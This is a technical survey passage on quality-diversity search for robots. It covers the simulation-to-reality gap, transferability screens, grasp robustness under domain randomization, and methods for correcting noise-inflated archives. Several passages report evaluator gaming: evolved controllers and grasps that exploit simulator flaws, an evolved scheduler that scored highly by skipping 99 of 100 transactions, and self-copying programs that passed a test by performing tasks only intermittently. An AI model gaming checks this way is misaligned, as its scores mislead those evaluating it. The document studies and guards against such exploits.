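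*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) reports how far controllers evolved in simulation walked on a real four-legged robot. The small robot had eight motors, and two parameters determined how they all moved. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best controllers averaged 1.29 m in simulation but only 0.41 m on the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 0.43 m, which suggests that some controllers transferred fairly well and others hardly moved.

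Each controller had only two parameters, so the team could map the whole search space with 5,500 tests on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one was noisier and seemed to have only one. In one corner of the map, controllers that did very well in simulation did very badly on the real robot. The team blamed the simulator's crude model of slipping feet. They also blamed gaits that keep the robot off balance, because small errors then grow quickly. Screening depends on there being controllers that work in both settings, and many covered more than 0.9 m in each, about as far as hand-tuned gaits.

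Searching for a repertoire can turn up simulator exploits that a search for one fast forward gait would have little reason to find. In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013), each stored controller took a simulated six-legged robot to a different point on the floor. Points directly to the robot's side or far away were hard to reach, and the few controllers that got there mostly used inaccuracies in the simulator to make movements that a real robot couldn't make. A QD algorithm rewards new destinations, even ones that no real robot could reach. The first solution to appear in such a niche has to be a simulator exploit, and the algorithm keeps it because the niche is empty.

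### Learning where the simulator is reliable

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux's transferability approach, which they used on the four-legged robot, leaves the simulator unchanged and steers the search away from controllers whose behaviour the simulator models inaccurately.

1. Evolve a population of 40 controllers in simulation. Describe each one by the distance it covers, the average height of its body and its final heading, all measured in simulation.
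2. Every 20 generations, take the controller that differs most from the rest of the population and run it on the real robot.
3. Compare the path of the robot's body in reality with its path in simulation.
4. Update a regression model that predicts this mismatch for any controller from its three-number description.
5. Continue the evolution with two objectives, the simulated distance and the predicted transferability.
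6. After 200 generations, pick the controller that walks farthest in simulation among those whose predicted transferability exceeds a chosen threshold.

If $p(t)$ is the position of the robot's centre at time $t$, the transferability of a tested controller is

$$T(x) = -\sum_t \left\lVert p_{\text{sim}}(t) - p_{\text{real}}(t) \right\rVert^2 ,$$

so zero is a perfect match. The regression model was inverse distance weighting, which predicts a weighted average of the measured values:

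$$\hat{T}(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, T(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the controllers tested so far, and the weight $w_i$ grows as the description of $x_i$ gets closer to that of $x$.

Cully and Mouret report that the transferability approach, with 11 physical tests, produced a controller that walked 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. This controller walked 0.10 m less in simulation than one optimized in simulation alone, but 0.68 m farther in reality. Mouret and colleagues also tried evolving controllers directly on the robot with 20 tests, improving simulator-evolved controllers by local search on the robot, and learning a model of the real distance itself. All three led to shorter real walks than the transferability approach.

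Recognizing gaits that won't transfer to the real robot can be much easier than predicting real performance directly. A model of real performance would have to learn the mechanics of a walking robot from a handful of tests. When the regression model predicts the simulator's error instead, the simulator still supplies the mechanics, and the model only has to learn where they fail. Simple rules can detect some of these failures. For example, many simulated robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a threshold on body height is enough to catch them. A similar rule could detect very rapid leg movements, which are another sign that a gait won't transfer.

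The screen is conservative. The best possible gait in simulation and the best possible gait in reality each covered about 1.5 m, and the approach found neither. Its measure scores only how closely simulation and reality agree, so a robot that stands still in both gets a perfect score. The approach therefore needs simulated distance as a second objective. It can also discard a good gait that walks farther in reality than in simulation, because the difference counts as a mismatch. The task was easy, with two parameters and many good solutions, so about ten tests might not be enough for a robot with dozens of parameters.

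### Predicted transferability inside a repertoire

Cully and Mouret built this screen into a QD algorithm, Transferability-based Behavioral Repertoire Evolution (TBR-Evolution). Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and each controller had 24 parameters. The descriptor was the position of the robot's body after three seconds. Quality measured how closely the robot's final heading followed the arc it had travelled, since a planner can chain movements more easily if the robot ends each one facing the right way.

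The algorithm extends novelty search with local competition, and a controller's neighbours are those with the closest endpoints. To the two original objectives, novelty and local competition on quality, Cully and Mouret added a third, which is to minimize the number of neighbours with better predicted transferability. For controller $c$ with neighbours $\mathcal{N}(c)$, this number is

$$\text{Trank}(c) = \left|\{\, j \in \mathcal{N}(c) : \hat{T}(c) < \hat{T}(j) \,\}\right| .$$

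Each controller is compared only with others that behave similarly, so one that turns sharply does not have to match the transferability of one that walks straight ahead. However, if every controller in a comparison depends on a simulator error, the least unrealistic one still ranks first.

Every 50 iterations, the robot ran one controller, drawn at random from the population or the archive. A camera on the robot estimated where it ended up, and the distance between the simulated and real endpoints measured the mismatch. A support vector regression, which fits a function to data while disregarding small deviations, predicted this mismatch from the simulated gait's footfall pattern. The pattern had one entry per leg and time step, recording whether the foot touched the ground. The function was linear, so each contact raised or lowered the predicted mismatch by a fixed amount.

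Transferability also took priority when a new controller challenged the nearest one in the archive. If the predicted mismatch of the new controller exceeded 5 cm, only predicted transferability decided the contest. Otherwise, the better final heading won. In an invented example, the archive holds a controller with a predicted mismatch of 12 cm and a heading error of 2 degrees. A newcomer with 8 cm and 20 degrees replaces it, because 8 cm is over the limit and only the mismatch counts. A later one with 4 cm and 10 degrees is under the limit, and it wins on heading. (The printed pseudocode is looser than this description. It also lets a controller with a worse heading win if its predicted transferability is better, so two controllers under the limit could replace each other repeatedly.)

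Cully and Mouret ran the algorithm five times with the physical robot. Each run took about two and a half hours, including 60 physical tests of three seconds, and the median run produced 375 controllers. To check the results, they divided the floor around the robot into 30 regions and ran the controller with the best predicted transferability in each. The median distance between the simulated and real endpoints was 13.5 cm. More than half of the controllers came within 15 cm and three-quarters within 20 cm.

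The regions covered movements of 20 to 60 cm, so an error of 13.5 cm is large for the shorter ones. Cully and Mouret considered it acceptable given the robot's size, its loose joints and the limited precision of its camera. A planner can also measure where the robot ended up and correct its course with the next movement. But every run included a few controllers with very large errors, from regions where the regression model predicted poorly. The model had ranked these controllers as the most transferable in their regions. Any search that maximizes a prediction can favour errors in the predictor, just as it favours errors in the simulator. Also, 60 randomly chosen tests leave much of the repertoire unchecked.

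The median repertoire had 217 controllers with a predicted mismatch below 15 cm. Cully and Mouret estimated that 100 to 150 of these were usable, based on the success rates of the tested controllers. The true number may be lower, because the tested controllers had the best predictions in their regions.

For comparison, they also used the transferability approach to evolve single controllers for one target point. With two physical tests per controller, the same ratio as for the 30 tested repertoire controllers, this method's median error was 23.4 cm. It needed 8 to 14 tests per controller to match the repertoire's accuracy. With 20 tests per controller it reached 4.5 cm, but at that rate 60 tests would yield only three controllers. A repertoire can thus spread a few physical tests over many behaviours, although the differences weren't statistically significant with five runs. The experiment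 doesn't show how much the transferability approach contributed, because both methods used it and there was no physical run of TBR-Evolution without it.

### Ranking grasps by randomized simulation

Domain randomization grew out of a 1997 proposal by the roboticist Jakobi to hide badly modelled physics in an "envelope of noise" so that evolution couldn't rely on it. Mouret and colleagues objected in 2013 that nobody had a general method for deciding what to make noisy, or how. Huber, Hélénon and colleagues tested how well randomized simulation predicts real success for archives of robot grasps in *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets* (2023).

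They used three QD methods to generate movements in which a robot arm reaches for an object and grasps it, and ran 7,183 of these movements on real robots with 32 everyday objects, including a mug, a hammer and a plastic strawberry. A Baxter robot with a two-fingered gripper performed 6,815 of the trials, a Franka arm, also with two fingers, performed 177, and a UR5 arm with a five-jointed hand performed 191. The robots repeated the simulated movements exactly, without adjusting to what happened. A grasp counted as a success if the object stayed in the gripper when the team disturbed it.

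All these grasps had worked in simulation, but only 34% worked in reality. A MAP-Elites variant that also optimized grasp stability reached 41%, compared with 31% and 33% for the two methods that recorded only whether a grasp succeeded.

The team then repeated every grasp 100 times in randomized simulations. The robustness of a grasp $\tau$ was the fraction of repeats that succeeded:

$$f(\tau) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} s_i(\tau),$$

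where $s_i$ is 1 if the grasp works in repeat $i$ and 0 if it fails. Each of four criteria varied something different.

| Criterion | What changed between repeats |
|---|---|
| Object state | the object's starting position and orientation, by about the error of the laboratory's vision system (5 mm) |
| Joint states | the positions of the robot's joints, by the noise measured on the real robots |
| Friction | the rolling and spinning friction, up to four times the original values |
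| Mixture | all of these at once |

All four criteria correlated with real-world success on all three robots. The average correlation was 0.27, and the weakest, for joint states, was 0.24. An average of 0.27 means a criterion accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in outcomes (0.27 squared). Yes-or-no outcomes tend to keep such correlations low, so the team also ran a more practical test, on the Franka arm with the mixture criterion, of whether choosing by robustness improves the success rate.

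| Grasps that the team ran on the Franka arm | Real success rate |
|---|---|
| Five least robust in the original archives | 38% |
| Random choice from the original archives | 44% |
| Five most robust in the original archives | 60% |
| Five most robust after a second search for robustness | 84% |

The second search was another MAP-Elites run that started from the grasps found by the first, but scored them on robustness to the mixture of perturbations. Sorting a finished archive by robustness helped, but using robustness as the score helped considerably more. Robustness is still a poor basis for discarding grasps, since even the least robust ones worked 38% of the time. The five best grasps from the second search had close to perfect robustness scores, yet 16% of the real attempts with them failed. These percentages also come from the robot with the fewest trials in the main study.

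### Errors shared by every randomized copy

Randomized copies of one simulator differ only in what the experimenter chose to vary. If $s(x)$ is the error they all share and $v_i(x)$ is the additional error in copy $i$, the average score of a controller over $N$ copies is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x) = f_{\text{real}}(x) + s(x) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i(x).$$

With more copies, the last term approaches its average, which is zero if the variations are centred on reality. Repeated sampling reduces random noise in the same way. Adding copies does not reduce the shared error $s(x)$, so a search that maximizes the average can still exploit it.

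The failures that Huber and colleagues catalogued include several such errors. Their digital model of a padlock was so coarse that some grasps held a part the real padlock doesn't have. Randomization moved the padlock a few millimetres and changed its friction, but every copy still had that part. In other grasps, the simulated gripper sank into an object and lifted it from inside, because the simulator modelled collisions crudely. Sometimes the gripper pushed on one side of an object, flipped it up and caught it in the air, which worked only because the simulated weight was wrongly distributed. None of the four criteria varied an object's shape or weight distribution. Huber and colleagues thought that varying the weight distribution could make the screen much more discriminating, but they called doing so realistically an open problem.

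They also suggested using the archive as a diagnostic tool. A QD search tends to find grasps that exploit weaknesses in the simulator, and the randomization criteria can identify the most fragile ones for engineers to examine. This would expose errors that depend on exact positions or friction. The padlock's phantom part would probably go undetected, because grasps that hold it could score as robust. Someone would have to compare the model with the real padlock to find it.

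A later grasping experiment met a similar limit. *Speeding up 6-DoF Grasp Sampling with Quality-Diversity* (2024) scored grasps by their robustness over 100 repeats that varied friction and the object's position and orientation. It then tested grasps of a bowl, a mug, a bleach bottle and a power drill with a Franka arm and an Allegro hand. Most failures came from a mismatch between the forces applied in simulation and in reality.

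A second simulator can catch some behaviours that exploit errors in the first. *Bridging the Reality Gap* describes evolving a ball kick for a humanoid Nao robot in two simulators with different strengths and weaknesses. The idea was that a behaviour exploiting one would probably fail in the other. The kick transferred to the real robot with reasonable fidelity. This method works less well when both simulators share an assumption. Most robot simulators, for instance, treat bodies as perfectly rigid, as Aljalbout and colleagues point out, so a movement that depends on a leg not bending could work in both.

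Physical tests don't share the simulator's assumptions, so the transferability approach can detect the padlock type of error if a test happens to involve it and the description of the behaviour reflects it. For example, a vector of foot contacts can't separate two gaits with identical footfalls if one of them relies on a motor being stronger than it really is. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), a review, discusses learned transferability and robustness to perturbations, and concludes that the accuracy of the underlying model still limits what the design process can achieve.

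### Current practice

Domain randomization is now one of the most widely used ways to bring simulated training to real robots. Aljalbout and colleagues say it contributed to robot hands that manipulate objects skilfully, four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human champions in races. Their general recipe combines it with other steps. Engineers first build a simulation that includes everything relevant to the task, reduce its errors as far as they can, and choose training methods that tolerate the remaining errors. Then they train in simulation, test on the real robot, adjust the simulator to match the results and train again.

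Some current systems use real measurements to correct the simulator during this cycle. Like a transferability model, a residual model learns the difference between simulated and real movements, but it adds that difference to the simulator's output so the search can continue where the original physics was wrong. This could recover good gaits that a transferability screen would reject. However, it requires predicting what the robot will do, which Mouret and colleagues avoided because it is harder than predicting that the simulator will be wrong.

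Aljalbout and colleagues also describe the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the simulated and real performance of several controllers. A value near 1 means that a better score in simulation reliably predicts better performance on the robot. If the value is near zero, improvements in simulation offer little guidance, even when the controllers do well on average. The measure suits archives because a user can choose elites from widely separated niches and check whether the simulator is equally reliable for all of them.

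*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites evidence that simpler simulators can produce navigation skills that carry over better to real buildings than those learned in more realistic simulators. It also lists an exploit that still affects simulated navigation, in which robots learn shortcuts through space they couldn't cross in the real world.

Grasp archives have grown too large for physical testing. Huber and colleagues' laboratory in Paris has a dataset of 62 million simulated grasps of 5,000 objects (Kappel, Khoramshahi and colleagues, *Towards Robust Prehensile Manipulation in Open-Ended Environments*, 2026). In experiments for that dataset, *QDGset* (2024) counted a grasp as robust if it survived three randomized trials. That is a much weaker test than 100 repeats, since a grasp that works in 80% of randomized simulations passes three in a row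 about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). A grasp that works in all the simulations because of an error they share passes every time. Kappel and colleagues are adding compliant control, which lets the arm yield to the forces it meets. This might narrow the reality gap by making the robot less sensitive to errors in the planned movement.

QD can also generate the tests. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses it to vary simulated scenes and find situations that challenge a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers then train the network further on its successful attempts and test the result on a real arm, with 20 trials per network and task. They give the original network the same amount of extra training on its old demonstrations, so that training time alone can't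 explain a difference.

Some researchers exclude unrealistic behaviour before the search begins. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, had a language model write the score and descriptors for four tasks, such as picking up a mug and opening a drawer, but set the range of possible movements by hand. The gripper had to start within a 20 cm cube around the object, point downwards, and then move 5 to 20 cm without descending. These limits make collisions and physically unrealistic motions less likely, but they also rule out movements that might have worked, as the upright-posture rules do for walking robots. Experts wrote the rules for judging success, which ran in the same simulator as the search. The mug had to touch the gripper and not the table, which could also happen if the gripper had sunk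 into the side of the mug.

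## Lucky evaluations and overestimated elites

A flaw in a simulator raises a controller's score every time the simulation runs, while random noise may raise it in one run and lower it in the next. MAP-Elites doesn't average out this noise, because it evaluates each solution once and keeps the highest score recorded in each niche. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slow walking controller that looks like the fastest of its kind because a sensor glitched during its only trial. Noise can also come from small differences in a robot's starting position or from random events in a game.

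### How a lucky score holds a niche

Suppose that every candidate for a niche has a true score of 50, and that each evaluation adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. After $n$ candidates, the expected value of the stored score is

$$50 + 10\,\kappa_n,$$

where $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now suppose that a better candidate arrives, with a true score of 60. The last column gives its chance of displacing the elite.

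| Candidates so far | $\kappa_n$ | Stored score | Chance that the better candidate gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 | 30% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82 | 1% |

If the archive had stored the elite's true score, the better candidate would have had an 84% chance of replacing the elite. After 1,000 candidates, the better candidate can replace it only with a lucky evaluation, which would raise the stored score above 82.

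Noise also distorts the whole map. Some niches are easy to reach and receive a thousand candidates, while others receive ten. Even if all the solutions are equally good, the busy niches will appear 17 points better. Anyone looking for exploits among unusually high scores should therefore check how many candidates competed in each niche.

Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually both better than average and luckier than average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out how much of each to expect. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $e$, the winner's recorded score exceeds its true score by an average of

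$$\kappa_n \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}},$$

provided that the errors are independent. With 100 candidates, an average true score of 50, and $s$ and $e$ both equal to 10, the winner records about 85 but is really worth about 68. Half of its lead over the average candidate is luck.

Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small, fixed set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. An overrated incumbent can block later candidates, which Hu and Tang call "lock-in". Their data were consistent with lock-in but couldn't isolate it as the cause. In MAP-Elites, lock-in follows directly from the replacement rule.

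### Solutions in the wrong niche

In section one's example, a contact sensor consistently missed light touches, so a four-legged gait passed for a three-legged one. When the noise is random, a single bad reading can cause this kind of error.

Suppose that each niche is one unit wide and the noise in the descriptor has a standard deviation of half a unit. A solution in the middle of niche A has about a 16% chance of landing in the next niche up, B. Suppose also that solutions of A's kind score 60, while those that really belong in B never score more than 40. After the search evaluates 20 solutions from A, there is a 97% chance that at least one will have landed in B. It will stay there, since no legitimate solution for B can beat it. Strong solutions spread this way into the niches of weaker neighbours, and the kinds of solution that belong there disappear from the archive.

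Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, measured how often elites end up in the wrong niche. They added noise to both score and descriptor in three tasks: a mathematical test function, a simulated arm with eight joints, and a simulated six-legged robot that had to walk to different points. With plain MAP-Elites, fewer than 20% of the elites belonged in the niche that held them. The grids had about 10,000 niches, fine enough that a little noise could push a solution across a boundary.

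### Correcting an archive

Flageat and colleagues call the archive that a search returns under noise "illusory". To find out what it really contains, researchers build a corrected archive.

1. Evaluate every elite again, many times.
2. Use the new results to estimate its true score and descriptor.
3. Insert all the elites into an empty archive according to these estimates. Where several fall into one niche, keep the best.
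4. Compute coverage and the QD-score from this archive.

In an invented example with four niches, re-evaluation gives the following results.

| Niche | Recorded score | True score | True niche |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 55 | A |
| B | 68 | 60 | A |
| C | 71 | 50 | C |
| D | 66 | 45 | C |

The original archive has a coverage of 100% and a QD-score of 279. In the corrected archive, the elite from B moves to A and displaces the one there, while the elite from D moves to C and loses to the one there. Two niches remain filled, with scores of 60 and 50, so coverage falls to 50% and the QD-score to 110. Noise only in the score would have inflated the QD-score but not the coverage.

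Flageat and colleagues re-evaluated each elite 512 times and took the median. A full archive of 1,024 niches therefore requires 524,288 evaluations, the same number as 512 generations of search in their main experiments. This makes the procedure better suited to comparing algorithms in simulation than to guiding a search, and it could not be run on a physical robot.

They used the median because a single extreme reading can distort an average. Five evaluations of 50, 52, 49, 51 and 400 have a mean of 120 but a median of 51. *When resampling to cope with noise use median not mean* (2019) analyses a class of noise for which taking the median lets a search succeed with only slightly more computation. In two such situations, a search that uses the mean is inefficient even with many more samples. But the median can also hide failures. If a robot runs well in 70% of trials and falls in the other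 30%, its median speed comes from a good run, so the corrected archive doesn't show the falls.

A smaller check can show how inflated the scores are overall. Hu and Tang tested the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that had played no part in selection, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average bias from the reported improvement and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Someone with a large archive could similarly re-evaluate a random sample of elites to estimate how much the QD-score is inflated, though this wouldn't correct the scores of niches outside the sample.

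### Evaluating every candidate several times

The simplest remedy is to evaluate each candidate $N$ times and average its scores before it competes for a niche. This divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{N}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many evaluations. With a fixed budget, the search can then consider fewer candidates. The next table shows this tradeoff for a budget of 1,000 evaluations in one niche, again with a true score of 50 for every candidate.

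| Evaluations per candidate | Candidates considered | Stored score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 82.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 57.9 |
| 50 | 20 | 52.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 51.5 |

Evaluating each candidate ten times removes most of the inflation but cuts the number of candidates the search can test to a tenth. Even 100 evaluations leave some inflation, because the algorithm still picks the candidate with the highest average.

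Fixed resampling is the most common approach in noisy problems. For example, *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), a paper on agents that learn a series of tasks, evaluates each candidate over 50 episodes before it can enter the MAP-Elites archive. With 1,000 candidates, this takes 50,000 episodes for an archive of about 256 solutions. Most of those episodes go toward precisely measuring candidates that a few episodes might have ruled out.

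### Adaptive sampling

*MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling* (Justesen, Risi and Mouret, 2019) proposed using evaluations only where a comparison is close.

1. Evaluate the candidate, average all its results so far, and find the niche that matches its average descriptor.
2. If the niche is empty, store the candidate there.
3. If the candidate's average score is lower than the elite's, discard the candidate and evaluate the elite once more. (With a noisy descriptor, do this only if the candidate has landed in this niche more than half the time.)
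4. If its average is higher but it has had fewer evaluations than the elite, return to step 1.
5. If its average is still higher after as many evaluations as the elite has had, make it the new elite.

Each failed challenge adds another result to the elite's average, so an elite with an inflated score loses its advantage as more candidates challenge it. A clearly worse candidate may need only one evaluation.

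The new results can also show that an elite belongs in a different niche. Justesen and colleagues call this drifting, and their algorithm moves the elite to the new niche, where it continues to compete. Each niche stores its ten best solutions so a runner-up can take over when the elite leaves.

On a test function with noise only in the score, adaptive sampling gave the best total quality, ahead of fixed resampling with 1, 10 or 100 evaluations. When the descriptor was noisy too, the archives built with fixed resampling got worse as the search continued, because unstable solutions gradually took over the niches. Stopping at the best moment would have required many extra evaluations to monitor the decline. On a simulated two-legged walker, fixed resampling with ten evaluations did best and adaptive sampling came second. The walker result comes from a single run, and each test-function result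 comes from only three.

The method needs drifting. When Flageat and Cully tested it without drifting, it performed worse than plain MAP-Elites. Re-evaluation gave each elite an accurate score, but a good solution in the wrong niche couldn't move out. In plain MAP-Elites, another solution with a lucky evaluation might have replaced it.

### Deep Grids

Flageat and Cully's own method, Deep-Grid MAP-Elites, does not re-evaluate any solutions. It stores up to 50 solutions in each niche instead of one, and it changes the search in two places.

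- To choose a parent, the algorithm picks an occupied niche at random and then picks a solution from it, with probabilities proportional to their recorded scores.
- Every new solution enters the niche that matches its descriptor. If the niche is full, it replaces one of the 50 at random, regardless of score.

No solution can hold its place permanently, however high its score. It can only leave offspring, slightly altered copies that serve as approximate repeat tests of it. If the parent really belongs in the niche, many of its offspring will land there too, and if they also score well, the algorithm will often choose them as parents. If the parent landed there by accident, most of its offspring will land elsewhere, and random replacement will eventually remove the parent.

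In the three noisy tasks, about 80% of niches in Deep Grid held solutions that belonged there, compared with fewer than 20% for plain MAP-Elites. Deep Grid also had the highest coverage and total quality after correction, though its lead in quality was smaller. Flageat and Cully judged each niche by the average of solutions drawn from it, and mediocre solutions in the niche lowered that average. A user who needs one controller per niche still has to pick one of its 50 solutions, and the highest recorded score may again be due to luck.

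The method relies on similar solutions behaving similarly, and Flageat and Cully tested it only with noise that affected all solutions equally. In later experiments by Flageat, Huber and colleagues, it did well when the noise was mainly in the score. It did poorly when the noise in the descriptor was large compared with the size of the niches, because offspring then landed in the wrong niche even if their parent was in the right one.

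### Re-evaluating the archive during the search

By 2023, researchers had begun to treat these problems as a field of their own, Uncertain Quality-Diversity, in which a solution has a distribution of scores and descriptors instead of a single value of each. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (Flageat, Grillotti and Cully, 2023) provides eight small test problems, each designed to expose one weakness in how algorithms handle noise. Researchers now compare methods using the same number of evaluations per generation, so a method that repeats tests produces fewer new solutions.

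Archive-Sampling re-evaluates everything in the archive in every generation, which works well for small archives. In the experiments of Flageat, Huber and colleagues, each generation had 1,024 evaluations, and Archive-Sampling stored two solutions per niche. With a grid of 256 niches, re-evaluation took 512 evaluations per generation, leaving half for new solutions. With 1,024 niches, it would have taken 2,048, twice the number available, so the method could not run on two of the five tasks.

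Their new algorithm, Extract-ME, avoids this by limiting repeat tests to a quarter of the budget.

1. Spend 75% of the generation's evaluations on new solutions, produced by mutation as usual.
2. Spend the other 25% on solutions taken out of the archive. Each niche stores up to eight, and those with higher estimated scores have a greater chance of selection.
3. Add the new results to each solution's record and update its estimated score and descriptor.
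4. Put each solution into the niche that matches its updated descriptor, and keep the best eight there.

At the end, the algorithm returns only the top solution from each niche. An elite with an inflated score ranks at the top, so it is especially likely to be tested again. The lucky result still counts toward its average, but later results dilute it. If an elite with a true score of 50 scores 75 in its first test and averages 50 over the next nine, its overall average is 52.5.

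In 10 runs per task, Extract-ME matched the best existing method on four tasks, measured by the QD-score of the corrected archive. It beat all existing methods on the fifth, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Adaptive sampling used so much of its budget on repeat tests that it explored poorly in the harder tasks. It was also orders of magnitude slower, because the number of evaluations one solution needs depends on the results of others, which makes the evaluations hard to run in parallel.

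The same change improved Policy-Gradient-Assisted MAP-Elites, an algorithm that uses reinforcement learning to produce better offspring. Flageat and colleagues used 32 of its 128 evaluations per generation for repeat tests instead of new solutions. The corrected QD-score rose in all three tasks, although the algorithm evaluated a quarter fewer new solutions.

Hu and Tang's experiments give less support to the idea that better noise handling improves the final result. They tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including one that chose the best rewrite on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. None of the rules reliably improved accuracy on unseen questions over whole runs. However, their loops kept only one incumbent, whereas noise can also make an archive lose entire kinds of solution.

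### High scores or reproducible behaviour

Even with perfect estimates, a designer may have to choose between a fast gait that sometimes falls and a slower one that never does. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) uses "reproducibility" mainly to mean how consistently a solution produces the same descriptor. This consistency matters because people and planners choose solutions from the archive by their descriptors. A high score is little help when a movement that should take the robot one metre to the left takes it somewhere else each time.

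Earlier methods usually treated high scores and reproducibility as compatible goals. Flageat and colleagues argued that in many niches no solution has both, so the user has to state a preference. They expressed it with two numbers: a gain of $\delta_r$ in reproducibility makes up for a loss of $\delta_f$ in score. If $f$ is a solution's average score and $r$ its reproducibility, a new solution $i$ replaces the elite $e$ when at least one of these conditions holds:

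- $f_i \ge f_e + \delta_f$
- $f_i \ge f_e$ and $r_i \ge r_e$
- $f_i \ge f_e - \delta_f$ and $r_i \ge r_e + \delta_r$

For example, suppose both $\delta$ values are 10. A newcomer with a score of 91 and a reproducibility of 90 replaces an elite with a score of 100 and a reproducibility of 80. The newcomer's score is 9 points lower, and its reproducibility is 10 points higher.

Applied repeatedly, this rule can go round in circles. The newcomer with 91 and 90 loses in turn to a solution with 82 and 100. But the original solution, with 100 and 80, would beat that one because its score is 18 points higher. A second method avoids this by ranking all solutions on a single number, essentially

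$$\tilde f = f + \frac{\delta_f}{\delta_r}\, r.$$

When the user can't state a preference in advance, a third method stores a whole trade-off front in each niche, and the user chooses after the search.

An older rule uses only the second of the three conditions, so it accepts a new solution only if its score and reproducibility are both at least as good as those of the solution it would replace. With this rule, the search got stuck on a benchmark where solutions with intermediate scores had poor reproducibility. The search had to pass through those solutions to reach better ones, but the rule rejected them.

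Flageat and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated robots, with 10 runs each. On two of the robots, the new methods also produced better corrected archives than earlier methods of the same type, though the evidence was weaker for one of them. This was a surprise, since the new methods were designed to enforce preferences, not to raise the QD-score. It may be partly because a solution with an erratic descriptor can occupy several niches, and after correction these copies end up in one or a few.

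On the Ant robot, the methods that evaluated every candidate 32 times did badly. Flageat and colleagues suspect that reliable gaits are rare in this task, and that the search can reach them only through brittle gaits that often fall. A brittle gait evaluated 32 times is exposed immediately, so it never enters the archive and leaves no offspring. Methods that started with two evaluations and re-tested later kept these gaits long enough to build on them. In simpler benchmark tasks, where the search didn't have to pass through brittle solutions, 32 evaluations worked better because the estimates were more accurate.

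Reproducibility is a poor goal on its own, because a robot that stands still repeats its behaviour perfectly. Reproducibility also doesn't guarantee robustness, which Flageat and colleagues define as continuing to perform in conditions absent from the search, such as a floor with different friction. Domain randomization is meant to turn robustness into reproducibility by including such conditions in the search.

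### Lucky elites and repeatable exploits

Repeated evaluation can distinguish a lucky elite from an exploit that works every time. The lucky elite's average score falls towards its true score, while the exploit's score stays high, so the exploit looks more trustworthy after each test.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports such an exploit in a comparison of systems that use a language model to evolve programs. In one task, a program had to put 100 database transactions in an order that would finish quickly. Each evaluation drew a new random workload, so the researchers re-evaluated the best program from each run to remove the effect of a lucky draw. The top program still scored 21,277, more than four times any other result, because it scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The validity check rejected lists with repeated or invalid entries, but not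 incomplete lists. The system that produced this program found the exploit in two of its 40 runs. The exploit didn't depend on the workload, so more draws would only have confirmed the score.

In another experiment, re-evaluation corrected for luck but did not reveal an exploit. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for bonus rewards that help an agent learn simple puzzles, such as fetching a key and opening a door. One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that adapts the direction and size of its steps, and the other tried random candidates. Metoyer scored each candidate by training three agents on each of two tasks, then re-evaluated the top three from each search with ten new agents per task.

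The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell by between 0.096 and 0.179 on a scale from 0 to 1. The random-search finalists' scores all rose, overtaking those of the CMA-ES finalists. Selecting finalists for lucky scores could explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why the random-search scores rose. Metoyer notes that the new random seeds may have contributed.

Metoyer then gave new agents an action that immediately collected nearly all the bonus available in an episode. With the best CMA-ES reward, the average learning score on one of the original tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 agents solved the task, compared with 20 of 20 without the action. The earlier re-evaluation used new random seeds but the same environments, none of which contained this action.

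Preferring reproducible solutions can help an exploit. The toppling tower from the first section falls the same way every time, so it records 1.4 metres with almost no variation, while a legitimate walker of the same height stumbles in some trials. The tower has the higher score, and a rule that also rewards reproducibility would increase its lead.

Resampling doesn't help when the evaluator is a fixed predictive model, because it returns the same prediction, with the same error, each time. *Quality Diversity for Reliable Data Driven Time-Use Optimization* (2026) uses such a model to recommend how people should spend their time to improve a health outcome. Its version of MAP-Elites also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and replaces an elite only with a solution that has a better balance of predicted quality and uncertainty. This should make the search less likely to exploit regions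 where the model has little data, but it would still let through errors whose estimated uncertainty is low.

Some exploits depend partly on chance. Ofria's self-copying programs, for example, performed their speed-raising tasks only some of the time. If the test had consisted of ten trials, and a program passed by not performing the tasks in any of them, only one in 1,024 of the programs that performed them half the time would have passed. But a program that performed them 5% of the time would still have had a 60% chance of passing, so longer tests might just have led to programs that performed the tasks less often.

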